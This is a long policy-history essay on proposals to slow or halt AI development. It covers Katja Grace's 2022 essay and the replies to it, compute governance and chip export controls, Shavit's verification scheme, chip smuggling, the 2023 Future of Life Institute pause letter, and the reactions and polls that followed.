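Grace thought AI safety researchers should hold stopping dangerous AI to the same standard as building a safe one. For about 15 years, people around her had set out to design a godlike, perfectly good AI. When others called this extremely ambitious, they replied that it was important and that they were very smart. But when the work proved too hard and someone suggested stopping dangerous AI instead, they answered that coordinating so many people was unrealistic. She wrote that there would be no AI safety community if Yudkowsky had given up on alignment at the first obstacle in 2005. Alexander had already partly conceded the point.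 When he told policy researchers how hard an agreement with China would be, they asked whether it was harder than alignment, and he let them win the argument.

Grace disputed the claim that technology is inevitable, listing valuable technologies in medicine, energy and genetics that people have slowed or left undeveloped out of caution. She also argued that slowing AI requires neither sabotage nor a world government. Her example was that almost nobody eats sand, because people know it would do them no good, even though no treaty forbids it. She thought that if AI is likely to kill its builders, spreading accurate information about that risk could have a similar effect, and stigma or similar laws in different countries could add to it.

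One LessWrong commenter pointed out a gap in the comparison with sand. Developers choose whether to build an AI 1 percent better than the last one, not whether to build a deadly AI or none. Nearly every step goes well and makes money, and nobody knows which one will be fatal. Even if 99 laboratories stop in time, the hundredth may still take that step. This is a serious problem for any halt that relies on each developer's own judgment, and a reason to prefer a fixed limit that applies to everyone.

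### Is it really an arms race?

Grace's reply to the fear of losing a race was that AI may not be one. Her basic arms race is a prisoner's dilemma in which building costs 1 unit and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. She then added a 50 percent chance that everyone loses 10 units if anybody builds, which gives these average results, with one's own first:

| | Rival holds off | Rival builds |
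|---|---|---|
| Hold off | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| Build | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Now the best choice is to copy the rival. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman later described.

With Grace's payoffs, building alone is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, and neither side should build at all when it is above 90 percent. The machine learning researchers she had surveyed that year gave a median of 5 to 10 percent for human extinction, which would make the game an ordinary arms race. But Grace pointed out that her payoffs were invented, and extinction is surely much worse than losing to a rival. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, building alone stops being worthwhile at about 8 percent, which is within the survey's range. People who agree on the odds can therefore still disagree about whether they are in an arms race, because they may differ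 on how much worse extinction is than a rival's victory.

Grace's more detailed model lets each side divide its effort between safety and speed. In one case, an unaligned AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and the rival puts all its effort into speed. Putting all of one's own effort into safety cuts the chance of finishing first from 50 percent to zero. It is still the best choice, because half of the safety work also benefits the rival, and losing to a fairly safe rival is better than winning with an unsafe AGI. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, one team's precautions did not help the others. Grace's conclusion depends on the rival using the safety research, and she acknowledged that friends had doubted this. She claimed only that the case for racing is far from obvious.

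### Betrayal, persuasion and the value of a year

Grace objected to calling a slowdown campaign a betrayal of AI researchers. She argued that many of them also feared AI's dangers, and that none had a right to endanger everyone else. Companies might well retaliate, but she considered this a risk to weigh, not a moral reason to keep quiet. Even if safety researchers had to stay on good terms with the companies, she argued, billions of other people did not. Similarly, if only fear of China kept the United States from slowing down, she thought China was in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

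Grace also doubted that persuasion was hopeless. Taxi drivers, a makeup artist and other strangers had followed the argument easily, and some were already worried. This is weak evidence, since agreeing with a passenger commits a driver to nothing, and one reader replied that friends and family thought the idea was crazy. Grace guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI laboratories might be enough for a decent slowdown, but admitted she had little evidence for this.

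Yudkowsky had dismissed a delay of a year or two as merely postponing the end. Grace answered that one extra year gives humanity eight billion more person-years, of which safety needs only a tiny part, and that politics can change quickly, as it did when Covid spread in February 2020. She thought ignorant regulators slow things down every day without meaning to, and that obstructing a field takes much less understanding than improving it. This is in tension with her hope that narrow AI could still deliver medical advances during a slowdown, because clumsy rules might obstruct that work too.

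Grace was undecided about some objections to a slowdown. Working at an AI company might teach people how to make AI safe, and faster progress now might make later progress smoother. But she doubted that the good intentions of the people switching on a dangerous machine would matter much.

### How other researchers responded

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, agreed with many of the essay's points but thought it defined "slowing AI" too broadly. In the comments on peterhartree's *Katja Grace* (2022), a forum post introducing the essay, he defined it as reducing the rate at which the world's AI capabilities improve. Many of Grace's examples, such as agreeing on best practices or taking more care over releases, were ordinary AI policy by that definition, and some were already happening. He agreed that few people had worked on slowing AI in the stricter sense. Grace's broader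 definition made a slowdown seem more familiar but also overstated how much support it had.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had two objections to a slowdown even if it were feasible. He thought overhang would make a later AI takeover easier, and that restrictions would tend to hit the careful developers. If the public demanded limits on companies building AGI, those with safety teams might be bound by them, while companies that scoffed at the idea of AGI could say they were only making powerful tools. This second problem depends on how lawmakers write the rule, since a compute threshold would apply to both kinds of company, whatever they called their products. Shah also thought his limited time would do more good in alignment research.

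About a year later, a LessWrong reviewer who had read the essay in draft guessed that it had been very influential. Around the time it appeared, the reviewer and many others had changed strategy, and slowing AI had become a common goal. The essay was not the only cause, because ChatGPT had just shown millions of people what AI could do, and Grace herself noted that others had recently come to share her view. The reviewer also had misgivings. Many of the arguments winning support for a slowdown, such as those about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation, would also count against many other technologies, and the reviewer thought technological progress had done too much good for people to oppose it so readily.

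## How dependence on scarce chips made a halt easier to enforce

Most people who dismissed a halt before 2022 thought that building dangerous AI would take only an insight and ordinary computers. Joy expected knowledge alone to be enough, McGinnis pictured researchers in a garage, and Yudkowsky thought laptops would eventually be powerful enough. By the time Grace published her essay, the strongest models depended on tens of thousands of specialized chips, in buildings that used as much electricity as a town. That dependence removed one of McGinnis's main reasons for rejecting a ban.

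The change began around 2010 to 2012, when researchers started training neural networks, the learning systems behind modern AI, on chips designed for computer graphics. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has since doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows about a millionfold in ten years. Developers kept paying for more because performance improved smoothly and fairly predictably as they added compute and data.

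### What one large training run needs

Several governments already use compute thresholds in law. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. These laws require developers to assess risks or publish safety plans, but they do not forbid training above the thresholds.

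Suppose a developer wants to do 10²⁶ FLOP of training in 100 days. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume the developer gets 40 percent of that. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip completes

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations.

Dividing 10²⁶ by this number gives about 29,000 chips. At the H100's 2022 release price of $34,000, they would cost nearly $1 billion.

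Sastry and colleagues put the power draw of a server with eight H100 chips at 10.2 kilowatts. The run would need about 3,600 of these servers, which would draw 37 megawatts before cooling and networking. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives a rule of thumb that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Each H100 is rated at 700 watts, so the data center would draw about 40 megawatts in total, enough for tens of thousands of American homes.

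A developer could make the same run less conspicuous by spreading it over a year, which would cut the requirement to about 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts. The threshold matters even more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a run of that size would take only about 290 chips for 100 days. A low limit leaves a wider margin of safety, but inspectors then have to look for a few dozen servers instead of a few thousand.

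### The companies that make the chips

Few companies can supply this equipment. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei design most AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia's chips provided over 66 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025.

Most of these companies have their designs manufactured by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC earned 69.9 percent of all contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, up from 64.4 percent the year before, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). Its sales were almost ten times those of its closest rival, Samsung.

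Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is fast, expensive and made mostly by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Manufacturers need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns on silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

High-bandwidth memory may be the best component to limit because it goes almost entirely into AI, so governments could restrict it with less harm to other electronics. By contrast, phones and personal computers share production lines for the most advanced wafers with AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, four leading AI chip designers accounted for only about 11 percent of that wafer capacity worldwide in 2024 and 2025. All three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage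 to last through 2027.

Yudkowsky thought that stopping a technology tends to require everyone's cooperation. But a few governments could do much to limit the supply of new AI chips, because the essential companies are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. These governments could make it very hard to build another large data center, though they could not stop people from thinking about AI.

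### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than the other things an AI developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

Compute is detectable because large data centers can cover several football fields, need cooling and power lines, and go through a long permitting process. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers with a capacity of around 100 megawatts existed in 2023.

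Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. But once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

Inspectors can measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speed. Nobody can measure talent that precisely, and governments that tried to control it would soon interfere with people's freedom of thought and association. The supply chain for chips is also concentrated, so regulators can track them from a few factories.

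Outsiders still cannot see what a data center is doing with its chips. From a satellite, a building used to train a forbidden model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions, and owners could put some facilities underground or inside other industrial sites. Regulators would need the owners' records, which raises problems of privacy and commercial secrecy. Sastry and colleagues also warn that control over compute could concentrate power, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing.

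That exemption weakens Kurzweil's argument that a broad halt would require totalitarian rule. Monitoring a few hundred industrial sites while leaving personal computers alone is far less intrusive than policing all technology. But this monitoring works only as long as dangerous AI needs such sites. Sastry and colleagues note that some specialized models, including military ones, may be dangerous with little compute.

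### Export controls as the first large test

The United States was the first government to use this dependence on a large scale, though its aim was to hold back China rather than AI. Its earlier restrictions covered chipmaking equipment and particular companies, such as Huawei. In October 2022 the Commerce Department broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. The United States and several allies also limit sales of lithography machines and other chipmaking equipment.

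The policy has since changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In April the Trump administration had begun requiring licenses for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy the earlier limits. It dropped that restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

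In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let China buy the more powerful H200. The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The rule limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that this could permit up to one million chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, says that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

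The latest rule, in force since November 19, 2026, addresses a gap in the earlier ones, under which Chinese companies could not import restricted chips but could generally rent them in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of compute, roughly the capacity of 760 H100s. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

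About 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Export controls are probably not the only reason for this gap, since American companies also spend more. Still, a few governments have limited a great power's access to AI hardware without its consent, which nobody has managed to do with algorithms.

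The export controls are only a partial precedent for a halt. They slowed China but not frontier development, because American companies could still buy as many chips as they could get. They also gave China a strong reason to develop its own supply. A joint halt would weaken that reason, but it would require the United States to restrain the companies that buy most of the chips.

### Checking what the chips have done

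A halt also needs a way to show a suspicious rival what existing chips are doing. Shavit (2023), then at Harvard, designed one in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. Shavit compared the problem to nuclear inspection, where the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb.

His scheme starts with software built into each chip. While a model is training, each chip holds part of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. At random moments, the software saves a copy of these numbers for the owner and records a short digital fingerprint of them for inspectors. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in false weights.

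The owner must also keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors use this record to test whether the declared training would have produced the fingerprinted weights, ideally without seeing the owner's secrets or repeating the whole run. A false record should fail the test, so inspectors can use one that passes to determine how much compute the owner used and whether the run broke the rules.

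Finally, governments track chips from the factory so that nobody can secretly stockpile them. Inspectors pick chips at random from the register, check their serial numbers, read their fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.

They do not have to check every chip. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and uses 4,030 of them for a year on a forbidden run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. (Shavit cautiously assumes that a cheater gets full use out of every chip, so the run needs fewer chips than in the example above.) A few of the chips will have saved no useful fingerprint, which leaves about 3.8 percent with evidence. If inspectors check *n* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one of these is

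1 − (1 − 0.038)ⁿ.

This reaches 90 percent when *n* is about 60. Smaller runs leave evidence on fewer chips, so inspectors have to check many more:

| Compute used in the run (FLOP) | H100s needed for one year | Checks per year if the owner has 100,000 chips | Checks per year if the owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ (GPT-3, a 2020 model) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
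| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. Assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, he calculated that about 232 inspectors could catch a violation with 90 percent probability. That is fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The world's stock of chips probably passed the total capacity he assumed during 2026, so the system would now need more inspectors. But a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would require only about a tenth as many.

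These numbers depend on parts that did not exist when Shavit wrote. Many older chips lack the security features his scheme needs. Inspectors also had no reliable way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so he expected owners to exempt some chips at first, and the scheme could then verify compliance only for the monitored chips. Because a run is legal until it passes the limit, Shavit calculated the odds only for runs that reach at least twice the limit.

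### Fewer chips for the same result

Even perfect inspections would slowly lose their value if the threshold stayed fixed. The EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms double training efficiency about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the 29,000-chip run after two years with about 3,600 chips of the same kind. Chips have also become about 1.6 times as fast each year. If both trends continued, the developer would need about 1,400 new chips after two years and about 70 after four.

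This calculation probably exaggerates what would happen during a halt, because both trends come from a period of enormous investment and new algorithms usually need large experiments to test them. But it explains why regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring more hospitals, universities and small companies under the rule.

Developers can also divide a run among several sites. Ten data centers with 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts each would attract much less attention than one with 29,000 chips. Sastry and colleagues think this would threaten detection if it became practical. Dividing a run would not hide the chip purchases, so a good register would still help. American regulators anticipated the tactic in their November 2026 rule, which counts linked data centers as one.

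A limit on training also leaves out the compute that developers use to run finished models. Sastry and colleagues cite an Nvidia estimate that this took up 80 to 90 percent of its AI workload. A smaller model can sometimes match a larger one by producing many answers and choosing the best. According to a November 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Governments could limit this use too, but that would restrict services that millions of people rely on.

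### Chips that inspectors could miss

Smuggling is the best-documented weakness. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate amounts to about a third of China's AI compute. If they were all in one place, those chips could do more than 20 of the 10²⁶ FLOP runs at once, but they are scattered among many buyers.

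The uncertainty makes inspection harder, because inspectors cannot draw a fair sample from a stock they cannot count. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented chips to Chinese customers, imported at least 136,000 chips from Nvidia. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

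Trade statistics also suggest a large hidden flow of chips to China. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Part of the gap arises because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records their next destination, and many of the servers are ordinary. But Nanos and colleagues think the high prices point to AI chips, and they conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China.

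These failures are weaker evidence about a joint halt than they seem. Reselling the chips is legal inside China, so American officials have been trying to stop a trade that the receiving country tolerates. If China joined an agreement, its own police and customs officers could look for hidden chips, but smuggling would remain a serious problem if China stayed out or cheated.

China's own chips would be harder for outsiders to count, because Huawei uses a separate manufacturing chain. For now that chain is small. Huawei accounted for roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025, and its data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the small scale to limits on chipmaking equipment and to unreliable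 software. Horinger is still large enough that a halt would have to include it.

Chips already installed are a bigger obstacle to a halt than new ones. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, enough for over 500 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. The computing capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. Berglas had proposed limiting the production of new processors, but that alone would now take years to have much effect. For recent designs, developers were still publishing frontier models trained on a chip a median of 3.9 years after its release.

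A halt also cannot recall models that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues estimate that training two such models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone with a copy can run or modify them with far less equipment than training required, and Shavit accepted that his scheme could not detect this. Chip controls are therefore much better at preventing the training of more powerful models than at withdrawing existing ones.

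### How long the advantage may last

Experts have more often said what could end this advantage than when it might end. Shavit expected inspectors to be able to detect the very largest training runs for the foreseeable future, as long as the best models continue to need runs that large. Sastry and colleagues warn only that the supply chain could change. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

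How long chips remain a useful point of control also depends on what a halt is meant to prevent. They could remain useful for many years if the aim is to stop anyone from going far beyond the current frontier, because competitors would need to reproduce some of the most complicated machinery in the world. Keeping everyone below a fixed level of capability could be harder, since trends in algorithms and chips suggest that within a few years developers might no longer need large data centers to reach that level.

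A halt could slow those trends, but it would start from whatever level they had reached. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because chips will spread and supply bottlenecks may ease. Cheaper monitoring would help a halt last longer. In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring would raise the limit on a pause from 19 months to about 32, but two rivals could not sustain a pause at all if the cost doubled.

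## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. GPT-4 could pass a simulated bar exam, according to SiliconANGLE (2023), and Microsoft and Google were by then competing to add chatbots to their search engines. Two weeks after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that took the idea of a pause from forums such as LessWrong to newspapers and parliaments.

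### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If companies could not arrange this quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write common safety rules strict enough to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

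The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of compute, watermarks on AI-generated content and legal liability for harm. They quoted OpenAI's recent statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit the growth of their compute, and said that point had come.

The Future of Life Institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that six months was not enough for all this. It mainly hoped the companies would use the time to agree on a safer way forward. It believed they would like a pause themselves but felt pressure to keep up with one another. The letter set a minimum length for the pause but did not say who would decide when to resume. Since nobody knew how to align a much more powerful system, a company that took "beyond a reasonable doubt" literally might have had to wait for years.

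The GPT-4 threshold was hard to apply. The institute suggested using training compute to measure a model's power, but Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had refused to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware or training compute. Epoch AI later estimated the compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take roughly 5,800 H100 chips 100 days. Only a handful of companies could exceed that in 2023, so the pause would have directly affected very few developers.

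The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Both signed, as did Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The list had more than 2,000 names within three days and eventually reached 31,810. Some early signatures were false, including those of Chinese President Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute blamed a leak before publication and began checking signatures.

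### Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide shutdown

A day after the letter appeared, Yudkowsky argued in *TIME* magazine that six months was far too short. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could take 30 years or more, and that if the first attempt failed, humanity would not survive to learn from it.

He proposed an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Countries would shut down the largest computer clusters, track every AI chip sold and cap the compute that anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. He thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

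In 2008 Yudkowsky thought a halt would need everyone's cooperation. By 2023 the strongest models depended on computing clusters large enough for other countries to find. His plan that year did not need everyone's consent, because the countries that joined would use force against those that refused, much as Bostrom had proposed for nanotechnology.

Some people who shared his fears thought the article was a tactical mistake. One expected safety advocates to lose credibility with people who wanted AI's benefits as well as its safety. Another called bombing Chinese data centers suicidal. Defenders answered that governments already treat nuclear proliferation this way, and cited Israel's airstrikes on nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, neither of which started a war. But unlike China, neither country had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of what would follow a strike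 on China.

Much of this quarrel was about how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky was almost certain that everyone would die if development continued, and on that assumption even a considerable risk of nuclear war is worth taking. The critic who called the bombing suicidal put the chance of catastrophe below 20 percent.

### Critics who did not want a pause

The letter's first citation was a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others. Three days after the letter appeared, Gebru, Bender and colleagues rejected it in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and distracted people from harm that companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic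 media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their products generate.

Gebru and colleagues wrote that the letter addressed none of these harms. That was too harsh, since the letter raised propaganda and lost jobs and asked for liability rules. But they were right that halting larger models would do nothing about models already in use. The institute replied that people could work on both problems. The two sides' demands overlapped, because the disclosure Gebru and colleagues wanted would have made a limit on training easier to enforce. Margaret Mitchell, one of Gebru's colleagues, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

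LeCun and Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, objected to the pause in an online event called *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). LeCun compared the proposal to the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press. He supported regulating products but not research, and said nobody could design seat belts for a car that did not exist yet. The letter's supporters often cited the biologists' agreement at Asilomar in 1975, but Ng thought this was a poor comparison because germs can escape from a laboratory, while he considered an AI escape implausible for decades at least.

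Ng (2023), in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, added that companies would not pause voluntarily and that a government moratorium would be worse, because it would hurt competition and innovation. He also thought six months would make little difference when AGI was decades away. That argument limits the harm a pause could do as well as the good, since it would delay the benefits of better models by only about six months. Both men relied largely on their belief that human-level AI was decades away. If it was much closer, the technology LeCun had compared to a car was already being built.

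Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more sympathetic. At an MIT event in April, he agreed that developers needed to be more careful as AI became more capable, but said the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", as SiliconANGLE reported. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023), he also said that an early version of the letter had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. He thought the signatories had overlooked the safety problems of what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. The company was then introducing plugins that let the model use the internet and other software, which a limit on training runs would not have affected.

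Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, called the letter "virtue signaling" in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). He thought its organizers had lost credibility with the developers whose help they needed. Fear of losing such credibility had kept many safety researchers quiet before 2023.

### What happened after the letter

No company announced a pause. Gizmodo (2023) reported six months later that AI development had sped up and compared the letter to a starting gun. Google was preparing Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and released it in December. Musk had registered an AI company, xAI, in Nevada a few weeks before he signed the letter, and he announced it in July. The timing of the registration gave critics reason to suspect that he wanted his rivals to stop while he caught up.

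OpenAI may have kept to the letter's main demand for a while without meaning to. Altman told the US Senate in May that the company had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, and in June he said it was "nowhere close" to starting. But this was a business decision that OpenAI could reverse at any time and outsiders could not check.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun for work on neural networks, left Google at the start of May to speak freely about AI's dangers. He had not signed the letter, but he thought companies should not scale AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it" (Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*). He told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that someone else would have done his work if he had not. He doubted that anyone could enforce a halt, because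 companies and countries could work on AI in secret. That objection is stronger against limits on research than against limits on enormous training runs.

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Bill McKibben, who had argued in 2003 that people already had enough technology, also signed.

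The statement made it much harder to dismiss the fear of extinction as an outsider's worry. But it called for no specific action, so executives could agree that AI might kill everyone without agreeing to build it more slowly. This allowed Altman to sign it in May after criticizing the letter in April.

Governments preferred oversight to a halt. In July the White House obtained voluntary safety promises from leading companies, which Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, called "not nearly up to the task". An executive order in October required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the tracking the letter had requested, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. On November 1 and 2, 2023, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, the European Union and 26 other countries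 acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. They agreed to cooperate on research and to meet again, but not to pause training.

### What Americans told pollsters

On April 3, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they favored or opposed "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Sixty-nine percent supported a pause, including 41 percent who supported it strongly.

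That wording mentioned only one side, so YouGov ran a second poll a few days later and randomly gave each person one of three versions of the question. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, then ran its own poll, telling people that some technology leaders wanted a pause and others did not.

| Poll, all in April 2023 | Sample | What people read first | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
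| YouGov, first poll | 20,810 | The letter and its warning | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, second poll | About a third of 1,000 | Nothing | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, second poll | About a third of 1,000 | The letter and its warning | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, second poll | About a third of 1,000 | The letter and its critics' reply | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities | 2,444 | Technology leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% |

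With groups this small, the second poll's margin of error is about five points, so the three versions gave practically the same result. The same question got eight points less support in the second poll than in the first, which is a bigger difference than any change in wording made. Still, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in every version.

Few people felt strongly about the danger. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, and only 4 percent chose it as the most likely cause of human extinction. More people expected AI to do good than harm, 48 percent to 31 percent. Supporting a six-month pause also requires no sacrifice from respondents, so these polls are weak evidence that voters would accept a long halt that delayed new medicines or raised prices.

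### How much the letter changed

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, later said that he had never expected an immediate pause. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he explained that he had wanted people to feel safe asking whether to slow down. He had already described a similar goal in April, according to China Daily (2023). In its own answers in March, however, the institute had called a pause by the companies its "central hope".

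The clearest sign of the letter's political influence is *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), by twelve members working on the AI Act. They cited the letter, disagreed with its "more alarmist statements" and promised rules for the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. They also asked the United States and the European Commission to convene a world summit. But they gave the spread of powerful AI as their reason for rethinking the law, and European governments had already added general-purpose AI to their own draft in December 2022. The letter probably strengthened or sped up rules that were already under way.

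Much of the rest would probably have happened anyway. Hinton had changed his mind as he watched Google and OpenAI build larger systems. Public support for regulation also predated the letter. In a Monmouth University poll in January 2023, 55 percent of Americans wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. Rethink Priorities found 70 percent support in April, but the two polls used different methods, and GPT-4 had come out in between. Congress was also unlikely to ignore AI for long when hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT.

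The letter made a halt something that well-known scientists could request in public. Grace had made the case for slowing AI three months earlier, mostly to readers who already worried about it. Even Ng complained that "doomsayers" had framed the debate better than the optimists had. But the request soon became more modest. By September, Aguirre was hoping that the British summit would help with "slowing down" AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a signatory, observed in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that no new laws had passed.

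## Whether a pause would reduce the danger or increase it

The 2023 letter made it respectable to ask for a pause, but people who feared AI still disagreed about whether one would help. That September, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum among people who all thought AI was dangerous. According to Scott Alexander's summary, *Pause For Thought* (2023), none of them defended the letter's six-month pause, though many had signed the letter.

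The campaigner Holly Elmore wanted a worldwide halt to frontier development until it was safe to continue. David Manheim wanted a regulator that would examine new models much as the Food and Drug Administration examines drugs. Others preferred a short pause just before AI became dangerous. Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, opposed any pause, and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI opposed a long one.

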